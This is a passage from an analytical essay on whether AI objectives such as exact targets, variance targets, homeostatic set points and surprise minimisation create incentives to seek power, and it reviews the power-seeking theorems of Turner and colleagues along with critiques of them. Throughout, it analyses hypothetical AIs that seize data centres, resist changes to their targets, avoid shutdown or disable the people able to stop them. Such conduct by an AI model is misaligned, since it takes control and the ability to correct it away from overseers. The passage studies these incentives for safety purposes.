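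One reply is that the gain from another count is tiny. Suppose the AI scores 1 point for exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and after its first count there is a one in a thousand chance that the number is wrong. If each recount catches and corrects nine out of ten remaining errors, six recounts reduce that chance to one in a billion. Further checking of any kind can then gain at most a billionth of a point. If seizing a data centre to help with the checking had even a one in a million chance of leading people to destroy the paperclips, the expected loss would be about a thousand times the largest possible gain.

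That calculation assumes that the errors in each recount are independent. If the AI's camera can't see one corner of the warehouse, counting a hundred times with the same camera won't help. Recounting also won't help if the AI has misunderstood the specification. These doubts shrink much more slowly, and they give the AI a reason to want new instruments and better ways of thinking. This is the part of Bostrom's argument that involves building hardware.

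More importantly, even a tiny gain is enough reason to act if the AI has nothing to lose. Bostrom makes this point about an AI told to make at least a million paperclips, and his AI is already too powerful for anyone to threaten them. The argument explains well why an AI that already had overwhelming power might use all of it on a small job, but it gives much less reason to think a weaker AI would try to get that power, because the weaker AI could lose the paperclips it had already made if the attempt failed.

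Some people expect that acquiring resources and technology would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs us. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't say the costs are low without knowing its desires, and we shouldn't assume that we do. This reply works well for an agent whose desires are unknown, but it doesn't help with the paperclip order, where we know what the AI wants. That AI has no reason to avoid using electricity, making an effort or angering people unless doing so threatens the paperclip count.

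Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop technology would only delay the milk, so the agent goes straight to the shop. This argument is convincing until the milk arrives. After that, Bostrom could reply that the agent may have misremembered the delivery, in which case discovering the mistake sooner would get you the milk sooner.

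*Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group post about this part of the book, lists several kinds of goal that should make large investments less attractive, including goals that take few resources to fulfil. An order for ten paperclips is such a goal, but verifying that it has been fulfilled takes few resources only if the designer also decides how much certainty is enough, or penalises the AI for the resources it spends on checking. Bostrom allowed for this by making an exception for goals that penalise plans with excessively wide-ranging effects.

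### Several set points at once

An animal needs water, food and warmth, but too much of any of them can harm it. Organisms keep such variables close to healthy levels, a process called homeostasis. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that designers should give AI systems objectives of this kind, with a set point for each of several variables and a penalty for going above or below it.

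A simple version of the score adds up a squared penalty for each variable:

score = −a₁(x₁ − t₁)² − a₂(x₂ − t₂)² − …

Each x is the actual value of a variable, each t is its set point, and each a is a weight for how much the variable matters. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. With every weight set to 1, missing one set point by 4 loses 16 points, while missing four set points by 1 each loses 4 points in total. The AI therefore can't make up for neglecting one variable by overdoing another, just as eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

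Every term in this score has the same form as the widget score, so the AI loses points for the variance of every variable on the list, as well as for every average that is off target. Adding set points therefore doesn't answer Armstrong's argument, and it can give the AI more things to control. For example, an AI with a set point for its workers' body temperature might do best by keeping them indoors at all times.

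Additional set points can still help a great deal if the variables are well chosen. In the widget factory example, a second set point could require that five people be able to stop the machinery. Under the ordinary policy all five can, so the score is still −9. A takeover steadies widget production but leaves nobody able to stop the machinery, so it scores −0.01 − 25 = −25.01. The AI therefore does better under the ordinary policy even if a takeover is certain to succeed. But if the second set point has less than about 0.36 times the weight of the first, a takeover that is certain to succeed scores better again. The number of people also has to measure real control, because five people who can stop the machinery don't provide much protection if the AI has convinced them never to do it.

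In this example the content of the objective protects people, because the designer had to think to include human control on the list. Pihlakas similarly suggests that one goal should be to avoid harming the human operators, which would act as a partial off switch. He also says he has used homeostatic objectives in workforce-planning software that has worked well for 15 years. This is good evidence that such objectives are practical, but it isn't much of a test of whether they prevent power-seeking, because that software has no way to take over its surroundings.

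Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to rest once its variables are close enough to their set points. On this view, an AI that has to make 100 paperclips would make roughly that many and then stop. A thermostat does behave this way, turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and it does nothing to secure next winter's fuel. But that is because it reacts only to the current temperature. An AI that chose plans by how well it expected them to keep the room at the set temperature would have a reason to secure the fuel. Pihlakas argues that long-term planning would often be counterproductive for an agent whose set points may change. That may be true, but it is a reason to plan less far ahead, and it could apply equally to a maximiser whose instructions often change.

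Changing a target could also cause trouble. Suppose people want to raise the widget target from 15 to 20. If the AI judges the future by its current target, it will lose 25 points if there are 20 widgets, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It will accept the change only if it judges each period by the target in force at the time, and even then it might try to influence which target people choose. Pihlakas wants agents that neither resist new targets nor bring them about, and he says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

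He also discusses a version of the counting problem in which an AI with an overly strong safety constraint might devote the whole universe to verifying that it was safe. His remedy is to give the checks diminishing returns, so that at some point the AI does more good by attending to another need. This works as long as some other need is unmet. When every variable is close to its set point, another check may still be the best use of free resources. A set point for the AI's own electricity use would change that. If the set point were 10 units and a seized data centre used 1,000, the penalty would be 980,100 points, far more than any recount could gain. The limit would have to cover electricity that other systems use on the AI's behalf, or the AI could set up a second system without a limit to do the checking.

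Squared penalties are most dangerous when ordinary means can't reach one of the targets. If the AI has to make 10,000 widgets and ordinary methods yield 25, the penalty for the shortfall is about 99.5 million points. Losing all five people who can stop the machinery adds only 25 points, so the target of five people no longer protects anyone. Pihlakas warns that an unachievable objective can take up all of an agent's attention because it always remains the furthest from being satisfied. He thinks the agent would sometimes have to give up such an objective, but leaves open how it should decide.

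Several agents with modest targets can also conflict. If one AI must keep a reservoir at 15 metres and another must keep it at 20, each scores better by disabling the other, even though neither target is extreme. Pihlakas suspects that such agents would need a hierarchy of authority, with people at the top who are liable for what the systems below them do. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposed simple grid-based test environments for homeostatic objectives, some with more than one agent, and the later BioBlue experiments gave related tasks to language models.

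## What happens when the variance itself is the target?

Asking for exactly 15 widgets penalises spread as a side effect. A designer could instead target the variance directly, asking the AI to minimise it, maximise it or hold it at a stated value. The factory in the earlier example has a mean of 15 widgets and a standard deviation of 3, so its variance is 9.

### Small, large or unchanged

If an AI only has to keep the variance of a factory's widget output small, the number of widgets doesn't matter. The easiest way to do this may be to cut the power, because output that is zero every day has zero variance. This is useless, but it requires no control over anyone unless somebody might turn the power back on. If the designer adds that the average must stay at 15, cutting the power no longer works, and the AI is in much the same position as one with an exact target of 15.

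Making the variance as large as possible takes much more power. If output can range from zero to a billion widgets, the variance is largest when the AI makes either none or a billion with equal probability. The AI therefore has an incentive to become able to make a billion widgets, even though it will make them only half the time. It also has reason to attempt a takeover that is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a takeover yields a billion widgets if it succeeds and none if it fails. When the chance of success, p, is small, the variance of the attempt is about p × 10¹⁸, which exceeds the 9 available without a takeover if p is above about one in 10¹⁷. With the same figures, an AI that maximises widgets would need a chance of about one in 67 million. The risk of failure hardly deters the variance maximiser, because it adds to the variance.

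An order to hold the variance at 9, by contrast, creates no incentive to seek power if the score is −(variance − 9)². The ordinary policy scores 0, the highest possible score, so even a takeover that was certain to succeed couldn't improve on it. But an AI in full control could also score 0 by varying production with a random number generator, so the designer would still want something to break the tie in favor of the ordinary policy.

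This works only if the target variance matches the natural variance. If the machines wear out and the natural variance rises to 16, the AI loses 49 points and has a reason to intervene. Setting a target of 0.01 is nearly the same as instructing the AI to make the variance as small as possible.

How the designer measures the variance also matters. Even if the true variance stays at 9, the variance calculated from 30 days of normally distributed output will typically be off by about 2.3. An AI scored on the measured variance therefore loses about 5 points on average by chance. It could avoid this loss by alternating between 12 and 18 widgets a day, but doing that reliably would take as much control as making 15 every day. Armstrong's argument then applies to the variance just as it applied to the widgets. Scoring the AI on the variance it predicts avoids this problem, but the designer then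 has to trust its predictions.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The exact-target score gives a number to each possible result, and the AI averages those numbers, but variance can't generally be calculated this way. Suppose one policy always makes 10 widgets and another always makes 20, so both have a variance of zero. If variance were an average of scores for individual results, a policy that tosses a coin between them would also have a variance of zero, but its variance is 25. So no utility function that scores each number of widgets w can rank policies by variance in general. One can if every policy has the same mean m, because the variance is then the average of (w − m)².

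The threshold formula from the earlier examples relied on averaging, so it fails here too. Suppose the AI wants a small variance, a successful takeover gives 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a failed one gives none. The attempt has a variance below 9 if its chance of failure is either below about 4.2 per cent or above about 95.8 per cent. In the second case, the variance is small because the factory is almost certain to make nothing.

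The designer also has to specify when the AI should calculate the variance. Suppose the target variance is 25 and the AI meets it by tossing a coin to decide whether to make 10 widgets or 20. Once the coin lands on 10, no uncertainty remains, and an AI that recalculated at that point would have reason to toss again. Variance from day to day is easier to handle because it depends only on what actually happened, so a utility function that scores whole histories can include it. Results about agents that maximise expected utility therefore cover targets for day-to-day variance, but they don't automatically cover targets for variance across possible outcomes.

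### Whose uncertainty?

Suppose the AI doesn't know whether this month's steel is good or bad, and thinks each equally likely. With good steel the factory averages 18 widgets a day, and with bad steel it averages 12. The standard deviation is 3 either way. The law of total variance splits the AI's uncertainty about tomorrow's output into two parts:

total variance = average variance once the steel is known + variance of the two averages

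total variance = 9 + 9 = 18

If the AI inspects the steel, the variance of its estimate of the widget count falls from 18 to 9, but the number of widgets stays the same. An AI whose score depends on how uncertain it is just before the count therefore gains 9 points from surveillance alone. If the unknown fact were whether the workers planned to strike, the AI could gain points by reading their messages.

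If the score instead depends on the variance an outsider would calculate beforehand, inspecting the steel doesn't improve the score until the AI acts on what it finds, for example by running the machines longer when the steel is bad. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, make a similar point about measurement in general. An observer who doesn't know the result of a measurement is as uncertain about the system as before, so reducing everyone's uncertainty requires acting on the system.

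An AI that must keep its own uncertainty at 18 has a reason not to look at the steel. If somebody tells it the answer anyway, it can restore the variance by making production more erratic. A related failure is well known in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Agents rewarded for being surprised tend to fixate on random noise.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses the law of total variance to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty, disagreement among several learned models, which more experience could settle, and noise that no model can predict. However, the models came to agree so closely that the measured disagreement was only about 10⁻⁷, so the paper replaced it with a count of how often the agent had tried each action in similar situations.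 A designer who wants to limit only one kind of uncertainty may have similar trouble measuring it.

### How much control does a small spread need?

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, gave a lower limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his model a disturbance occurs, a regulator chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then:

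number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

If the factory can break down in 12 ways and the AI has only 4 responses, at least 3 levels of output remain possible. To make 15 widgets whatever happens, the AI needs at least 12 responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

The assumption about outcomes is often false. If the factory keeps a stock of finished widgets, customers may get 15 a day through many different breakdowns without the AI doing anything. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, treats such buffering as an objection to Ashby. Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. But Ashby had already proved a version of the law that subtracts whatever variety the surroundings absorb by themselves, as a warehouse of widgets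 can.

Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns information. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. Their main theorem is:

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most that can be removed without looking + information gathered

Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut. A controller that can only flip the valve or leave it alone can't reduce the uncertainty without looking, but one bit of information is enough for it to choose the right action. If the controller could force the valve shut, it would need no information.

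Entropy differs from variance. A factory that makes 14 or 16 widgets with equal chances has 1 bit of entropy, and so does one that makes 5 or 25, although their variances are 1 and 100. For a normal distribution the two are closely linked, because halving the standard deviation removes exactly 1 bit. Reducing it from 3 to 0.1 removes about 4.9 bits. The theorem covers a single act of control, and *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, extends the approach to continuous quantities. If the AI makes one correction a day and can't steady production without looking, it needs at least about 4.9 bits of relevant information a day, which is less than the 8 bits a computer commonly uses to store one letter.

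This is a minimum, and finding those few bits might mean monitoring many things. Still, neither limit implies that steady production requires power over people. The limits are the same whether the information comes from a gauge on a machine or a wiretap on a worker's phone, and a negotiation and a threat each count as one response. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar limits on how well a cell can control the numbers of its own molecules.

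Ashby's law also takes the disturbances as given. An AI with too few responses to handle every kind of strike might find it easier to make strikes impossible, and we can't use the law to predict when it would. An AI can also regulate production well whether or not it is in charge. Ashby pointed out that a perfect regulator gives complete control of the outcome to whoever sets its target. If the factory's owner can change the target from 15 to 20 and the AI complies, the AI's ability to keep production steady adds to the owner's power.

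Ashby applied his law to dictators. He argued that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he said this still had to be tested. If he was right, one person can't hold a whole country steady, but this limit would restrict an AI much less if it could handle far more information than a person.

### Agents that minimise surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents whose only reward was for finding themselves in familiar situations. During each episode the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has visited so far. Its reward for a new state is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gave it. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reward for a state s is:

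reward = −(s − μ)² / 2σ² − log σ − a constant

The agent scores well by staying close to its average so far and keeping the spread small. No designer sets that average in advance, as one might set a target of 15 widgets. The reward for a given state changes as the agent gains experience, so Berseth and colleagues included the current average, spread and step number in the agent's input. Standard learning methods could then treat a score for a distribution as an ordinary reward.

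In games where things go wrong on their own, the agents learned useful skills. In Tetris, a full board is unusual, so the agent learned to clear rows, and after training it played almost perfectly. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. By contrast, agents that sought novelty piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff. These novelty-seeking agents show what can happen when the goal is to increase variance, but they had little need to gain control because the games already produced plenty of disorder.

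One game tested whether an agent would accept more surprise now for less later. Enemies chased the agent through a house, and it could escape to a safe room through doors that moved between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, even though searching was more surprising at first. It discovered the room only with an extra reward for exploring. The result shows that an agent can learn to accept surprise now for stability later, as Armstrong's argument requires, but this agent did so by retreating to the safe room.

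Berseth and colleagues suggested that minimising surprise might make faulty rewards less dangerous by discouraging unusual behaviour. That is plausible where ordinary behaviour keeps things familiar, but in a changing world an agent may have to do something drastic to keep them that way. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports a milder use in simulated energy pricing, where adding a surprise-minimising reward to the usual one, at a weight of about 0.12, made energy use steadier.

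In a static world, an agent can minimise surprise by doing nothing. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the agent switch between minimising and maximising entropy, depending on how much entropy it could control. Furutanpey and Dustdar instead use a single reward function that rewards learning and penalises unpredictable noise. Once the agent has learned what it can, only the penalty is left, so it moves towards less noisy situations. They tested this only in two small grid worlds.

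The clearest evidence about control comes from Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*. Their simplest environment has an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can stop a particle permanently by tagging it. What the agent learned to do depended on whose uncertainty the reward concerned, and about what:

| What the reward favours | What the agent tended to do |
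|---|---|
| Familiar observations, as in SMiRL | Hid in the empty room and left the particles moving |
| Gaining information about the surroundings | Found the particles and watched them |
| Beliefs about the surroundings that stay much the same throughout | Found the particles and stopped them |

The pattern was similar in a version of Doom with approaching monsters. An agent with the information reward kept a monster in the centre of its view, while one with the reward for stable beliefs turned steadily and shot the monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues warned that, without safeguards, such an agent might learn to "trap or destroy" living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. They also expected several robots with this objective to disable one another.

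The experiments show that a reward for a predictable world can make control a better strategy than hiding or watching. However, the designers had given the agent a tagging action that always worked, and the particles couldn't retaliate, so the agent risked nothing by trying to control them.

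## Do the power-seeking theorems show that structure, not content, is to blame?

Each example so far has concerned whether control would improve an AI's score on one objective. The power-seeking theorems are instead about how often the choice that gives more power is best when the agent's situation is fixed and its objective varies. If that choice is best for nearly every objective, the content of the objective would seem to matter little.

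### Three pieces of fruit

A robot can go left, where there is a cherry, or right, where it can choose between an apple and a banana. Its utility function scores one fruit 10, one 5 and one 0, but we don't know which is which. The table lists the six possibilities and which fruit four different robots would take in each.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Takes the highest score | Takes the lowest score | Takes a score of exactly 5 | Takes any score of 3 or more, at random |
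|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | cherry | banana | apple | cherry or apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | cherry | apple | banana | cherry or banana |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple | banana | cherry | cherry or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple | cherry | banana | apple or banana |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | banana | apple | cherry | cherry or banana |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | banana | cherry | apple | apple or banana |

The robot that takes the highest score goes right in four cases out of six. If a scoring sends it to the cherry, swapping the cherry's score with the apple's sends it to the apple, and swapping the cherry's score with the banana's sends it to the banana. Every scoring that favours the cherry therefore has two partners that favour going right, and no two of these scorings share a partner. The same argument works for any three scores, so going right is at least as good as going left for at least two thirds of the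 relabelled utility functions.

The robots that take the lowest score or a score of exactly 5 also go right in four of the six cases. The last robot, a simple satisficer, is equally likely to go left or right in four cases and certain to go right in the other two.

Changing the robot's decision rule makes little difference to how often it goes right, which is evidence that replacing maximising with another rule won't remove the tendency by itself. But the content of the objective still matters. Once we fix the rule, the robot's choice depends entirely on which fruit has which score, the only thing that varies between the rows.

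### Positions with more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results of this kind for a Markov decision process. This is a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. Their measure of power is the agent's average ability to collect reward:

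power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward starting from s − reward at s)

The average is over many reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and can't change it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off gets the same reward at every step, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the one with the higher reward. That reward averages 2/3, so the agent's power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

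These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward being off and nothing else, being off is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore start with any collection of reward functions and consider every way of rearranging the rewards among states. They say that one state has more power than another for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the other, so "most" can mean exactly half.

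The theorems also require a symmetry in the environment. Each policy the agent could follow from a position gives it one option, which is a record of how much time it spends in each state, with later time given less weight. One position's options contain a copy of another's if swapping some pairs of states turns every option at the second position into an option at the first. In the fruit example, swapping the cherry and the apple turns the option on the left into one of the options on the right.

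When this condition holds, the position with more options has at least as much power under most relabellings. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about actions. If two actions lead into parts of the environment that the agent can't otherwise reach, and one part contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger part tends to be optimal.

Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem with a weaker condition, for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent's score depends only on the state or cycle of states it ends up in. If it can be off or settle in any of 999 other states, and all 1,000 rewards are different, being off is best in only one of every thousand relabellings. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost can reach only one final screen, while a player who avoids it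 can reach thousands, so avoiding the ghost is best for most reward functions.

An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example from the work on power-seeking theorems, one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3. With random rewards, the route to the lower-power position is best two thirds of the time, because the other route is a detour for most reward functions.

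These results are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care a lot about the future would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the fruit argument requires a retargetable decision procedure but not a maximiser. A procedure is retargetable if we can redirect its choice to other outcomes by changing its objective.

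Let A be the outcomes an agent can reach without gaining power and B the outcomes it can reach by gaining it. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if there are n relabellings with two properties. Whenever the procedure favours A under some objective, it favours B under each of the n relabelled versions. And these versions are all distinct, so that we never count one twice. It follows that:

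relabelled objectives that favour B ≥ n × relabelled objectives that favour A

In the fruit example, n is 2. If B contains n copies of A, Turner and Tadepalli show that this inequality holds for each of these rules:

- maximising expected utility
- minimising expected utility
- choosing every option with some probability, which rises exponentially with its expected utility
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them
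- satisficing, in the sense of picking at random from the options above a threshold
- quantilising, if the agent starts from a distribution in which every option is equally likely

A more general theorem covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. This includes an agent that aims for a specific expected utility, like the robot that takes a score of exactly 5. The satisficing result applies to one definition of a satisficer, and Jobst Heitzig has disputed Turner's reading of it. The quantilising result doesn't cover agents that start from ordinary human behaviour, although Turner warns that those may not be safe either.

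Armstrong's AI, told to make exactly 15 widgets, maximises −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. That makes it a maximiser rather than an agent that aims for a stated expected utility. Relabelling its score can move the target from 15 to 25, but it can also give the top score to a world with 10³⁰ widgets. The theorem is about the whole family of relabelled scores, and Armstrong's AI has only one of them.

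The theorem's result also depends on how we describe the options. In the table of five widget policies, each policy yields one number of widgets, and policies 1 to 3 are ordinary. If we shuffle the scores among those five numbers, an ordinary policy is best three fifths of the time. To get the opposite result, we have to assume that an AI in control could choose among many outcomes, including 10 or 15 widgets as well as 10³⁰. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

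Variance targets need separate treatment because a variance generally isn't an average of scores, but the swapping argument still works. An AI that aims for a small variance chooses based only on the probabilities of the outcomes and the numbers attached to them. If we swap those numbers between outcomes, its choice switches accordingly. So where B contains copies of A, the count still applies to an AI with a variance target.

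Some procedures aren't retargetable. A robot that always goes left, whatever the scores, can't be redirected to the apple. But such a robot can't do much, and Turner and Tadepalli expect useful general-purpose systems to be retargetable because people want to give them many different tasks.

The result also depends on what we relabel. The main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. An agent that scores actions and takes the highest-scoring one will choose a fatal action under four fifths of the relabellings. An agent that scores final outcomes will climb down under most relabellings, because staying alive lets it reach many more outcomes. The game is the same in both cases, so the layout of the environment doesn't by itself determine whether most relabellings lead the agent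 to stay alive.

### When more options are not enough

Having more options doesn't guarantee the symmetry, which has to be checked separately. Suppose that going left gets the robot a cherry for certain, while going right lets it choose between two gambles. One gives a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of a banana, and the other reverses these chances. The right has more options, but it doesn't contain a copy of the left, because no relabelling of the fruits can turn a certainty into a gamble.

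If the scores are 10, 5 and 0, going right is still better in four cases out of six. The robot goes left only when the cherry is worth 10, since the better gamble is worth at least 7 whenever the 10 is on the right. But if the scores are 10, 8 and 0, going left is better in four cases out of six, because a cherry worth 8 is also better than the best gamble, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The result now depends on the scores, so there is no general tendency to go right.

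This matters for power-seeking because an attempt to take control is usually a gamble. If an ordinary policy reliably produces 15 widgets and a takeover may fail, the results of attempting a takeover don't include an exact copy of the ordinary result. The attempt could still be best for most objectives, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their symmetry condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. The theorems are most secure when the agent can gain power without risk, and least secure when it must risk what it already has. Those risks determined the answer in most of the widget examples.

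### Objectives over a few features

Relabelling assumes that any state could have received any reward. But designers usually score a few observable features, such as the number of widgets, the points in a game or the distance a robot has walked, rather than choosing a separate reward for each state. Most relabellings of such an objective would reward one state and penalise a nearly identical one for no reason.

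Turner has extended the argument to these objectives by relabelling the weights of the features instead of the rewards of the states. Suppose an agent can go left and end up on a triangle, or go right and end up on a circle or a star. The designer chooses a weight for each shape. Two of the three shapes are on the right, so going right is at least as good under at least two thirds of the ways to reassign those weights among the shapes, as in the fruit example.

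A symmetry between states carries over to the features only if the two are compatible. It is enough that swapping two states and then reading off the features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping their labels. This holds for the shapes, but often not for quantities. Suppose an agent can either gain a tonne each of iron and coal or give away a tonne of each, and its score is a weighted sum of what it has. It gains the resources if both weights are positive and gives them away if both are negative. Swapping the two weights never changes its choice, because their sum stays the same, so the theorem doesn't establish a tendency either way.

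An order to maximise or minimise a single quantity is even simpler, because it has only one feature and so there are no weights to swap. The choice between gaining and giving away widgets depends on whether the weight is positive or negative, and on the other factors in the earlier comparisons. The widget objective belongs to a huge family in which control is usually best if we relabel every state separately, but it is the only member of its family if we relabel only the features. In that case, the theorem adds nothing to a direct calculation.

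Adding features can also weaken the tendency. Suppose an agent makes three moves, each with two alternatives, and the first decides whether it stays on. In this model, a switched-off agent still chooses moves, but they have no effect. If the objective can assign a different value to each sequence of moves, the agent stays on in four sequences and is off in the other four, so there is no tendency to stay on. If the objective can depend only on what the agent observes, the agent may stay on in four different histories but be off in only one. The tendency to stay on appears when the objective can't depend on the agent's own actions.

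This resembles the earlier contrast between scoring outcomes and scoring conduct. It means that we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of options alone. An objective about conduct still isn't necessarily safe, since half of the relabelled versions favour staying on.

### What training changes

A designer chooses a reward function, and training then produces a policy, partly by chance. Retargetability can then be a property of the training process. This requires that, after we swap the rewards, training is at least as likely to produce an agent that ends up in the matching copy of A as it was to produce one that ends up in A before the swap. If this holds for n suitable swaps, and for every reward function in a set that the swaps don't lead out of, then at least n times as many relabelled reward functions will tend to produce agents that go to B as agents that go to A.

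Researchers can test this condition in simulations without knowing what goal an agent has learned, by changing which outcome they reward and checking whether the trained agent pursues it. Turner and Tadepalli prove a result of this kind for a small learning problem with five actions. The agent tries different actions, learns their rewards and then uses the one that seems best. Four of the actions count as B and one as A, and the ratio is at least four to one.

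In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for the items a player holds when the game stops. A player who stays in the first room can get only a key, while one who explores three more rooms can also get a sword. If the key has the higher weight and the agent stays put, swapping the weights should make it fetch the sword, but only if the training process can find the sword. An older algorithm, DQN, explored too poorly to leave the first room under any choice of reward. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that agents too weak to gain power today won't show a tendency to seek it. They present the extension to advanced real-world agents as speculation.

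A trained agent also does not necessarily pursue its reward. Turner has argued that reward shapes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will seek more of it in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli include this caveat in their paper. The caveat affects how much we can infer from counting reward functions, because the goals that training produces might be distributed quite differently from those functions.

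Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training in another way, by assuming that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Several goals can fit those rewards and still differ about situations that never arose in training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so. This is more informative than a count over all goals, because training has already ruled some of them out. But the result still depends on how probable each remaining goal is, and an agent that has learned general lessons about what people want may treat new situations much as its designers hoped.

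### Could the AI easily have wanted something else?

The count would support a prediction if an AI could just as easily have had any of the relabelled objectives. Thorstad rejects that assumption. In his example, he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values makes robbery the better choice, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, and valued those at −150 and −500, three quarters of the relabellings would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

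This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. Turner and colleagues had already noted that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) answers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this difficulty needs a separate argument. A theorem that leaves out the designer's judgement shows at most that designers should use judgement when choosing a reward function.

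Some mistakes in training do look like relabellings. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys and chests had gone together in training, so training could easily have put the weight on keys instead of chests. But the website designer in the earlier example left out diversity and well-being altogether, an error that no swap of the existing weights would produce. To use the count as a forecast, we would need to know how often errors resemble swaps.

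In his second objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. In the earlier example, being off was best in only one relabelling in a thousand. If Dreamland has 999,000 states and the 999 other states remain, the best state is in Dreamland for 99.9 per cent of relabellings. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should go there and stay.

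Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If we accept the result, we have an easy way to make AI systems safe. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, but then we have given up counting states and can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state.

The reply seems right. A widget maximiser gets no widgets in any Dreamland state, so making Dreamland larger gives it no reason to go there. For this objective, all of Dreamland counts as one outcome. The theorem still holds if we count only differences that could matter to the objective, but we can't identify those differences without knowing something about the objective's content.

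His third objection is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking to disempower humanity. An AI with harmful plans would have reason to resist people who tried to stop it, but this doesn't show that an AI will have harmful plans. An agent that tries to put itself in the best position to save the whales also seeks power under Turner and colleagues' definition. Thorstad may be too quick to separate the two, because an AI that wants to stay on could have a reason to control whoever can shut it down. But the strength of that reason depends on what the AI would have to give up and what else it could do, and in the theorems avoiding shutdown often only requires a different first move.

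Thorstad (2024) also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model their minds with simple forms of reinforcement learning. The 2022 theorem partly avoids this objection because it covers any retargetable procedure, not only reinforcement learning. It doesn't address the related point that a sophisticated agent might understand and care about moral reasons. An agent that reliably understands and cares about such reasons, whatever instructions people give it, is less retargetable.

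### Random desires and random agents

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also picks desires at random, but finds no bias towards survival. Much of the difference comes from what each model assigns scores to. In the Pac-Man example, death by the ghost leads to one final state with one reward, whereas Gallow gives a separate score to each way the world could turn out, including the many ways it could turn out after an AI has gone. His approach is closer to an objective such as the number of accidents worldwide, which keeps changing after the AI is switched off.

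Gallow did find a bias towards keeping options open, but this doesn't lead directly to disempowering people either. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also points out that an agent biased towards leaving an option open needn't be biased towards making it as secure as possible. For example, a factory manager might avoid burning down a spare workshop but not post guards around it.

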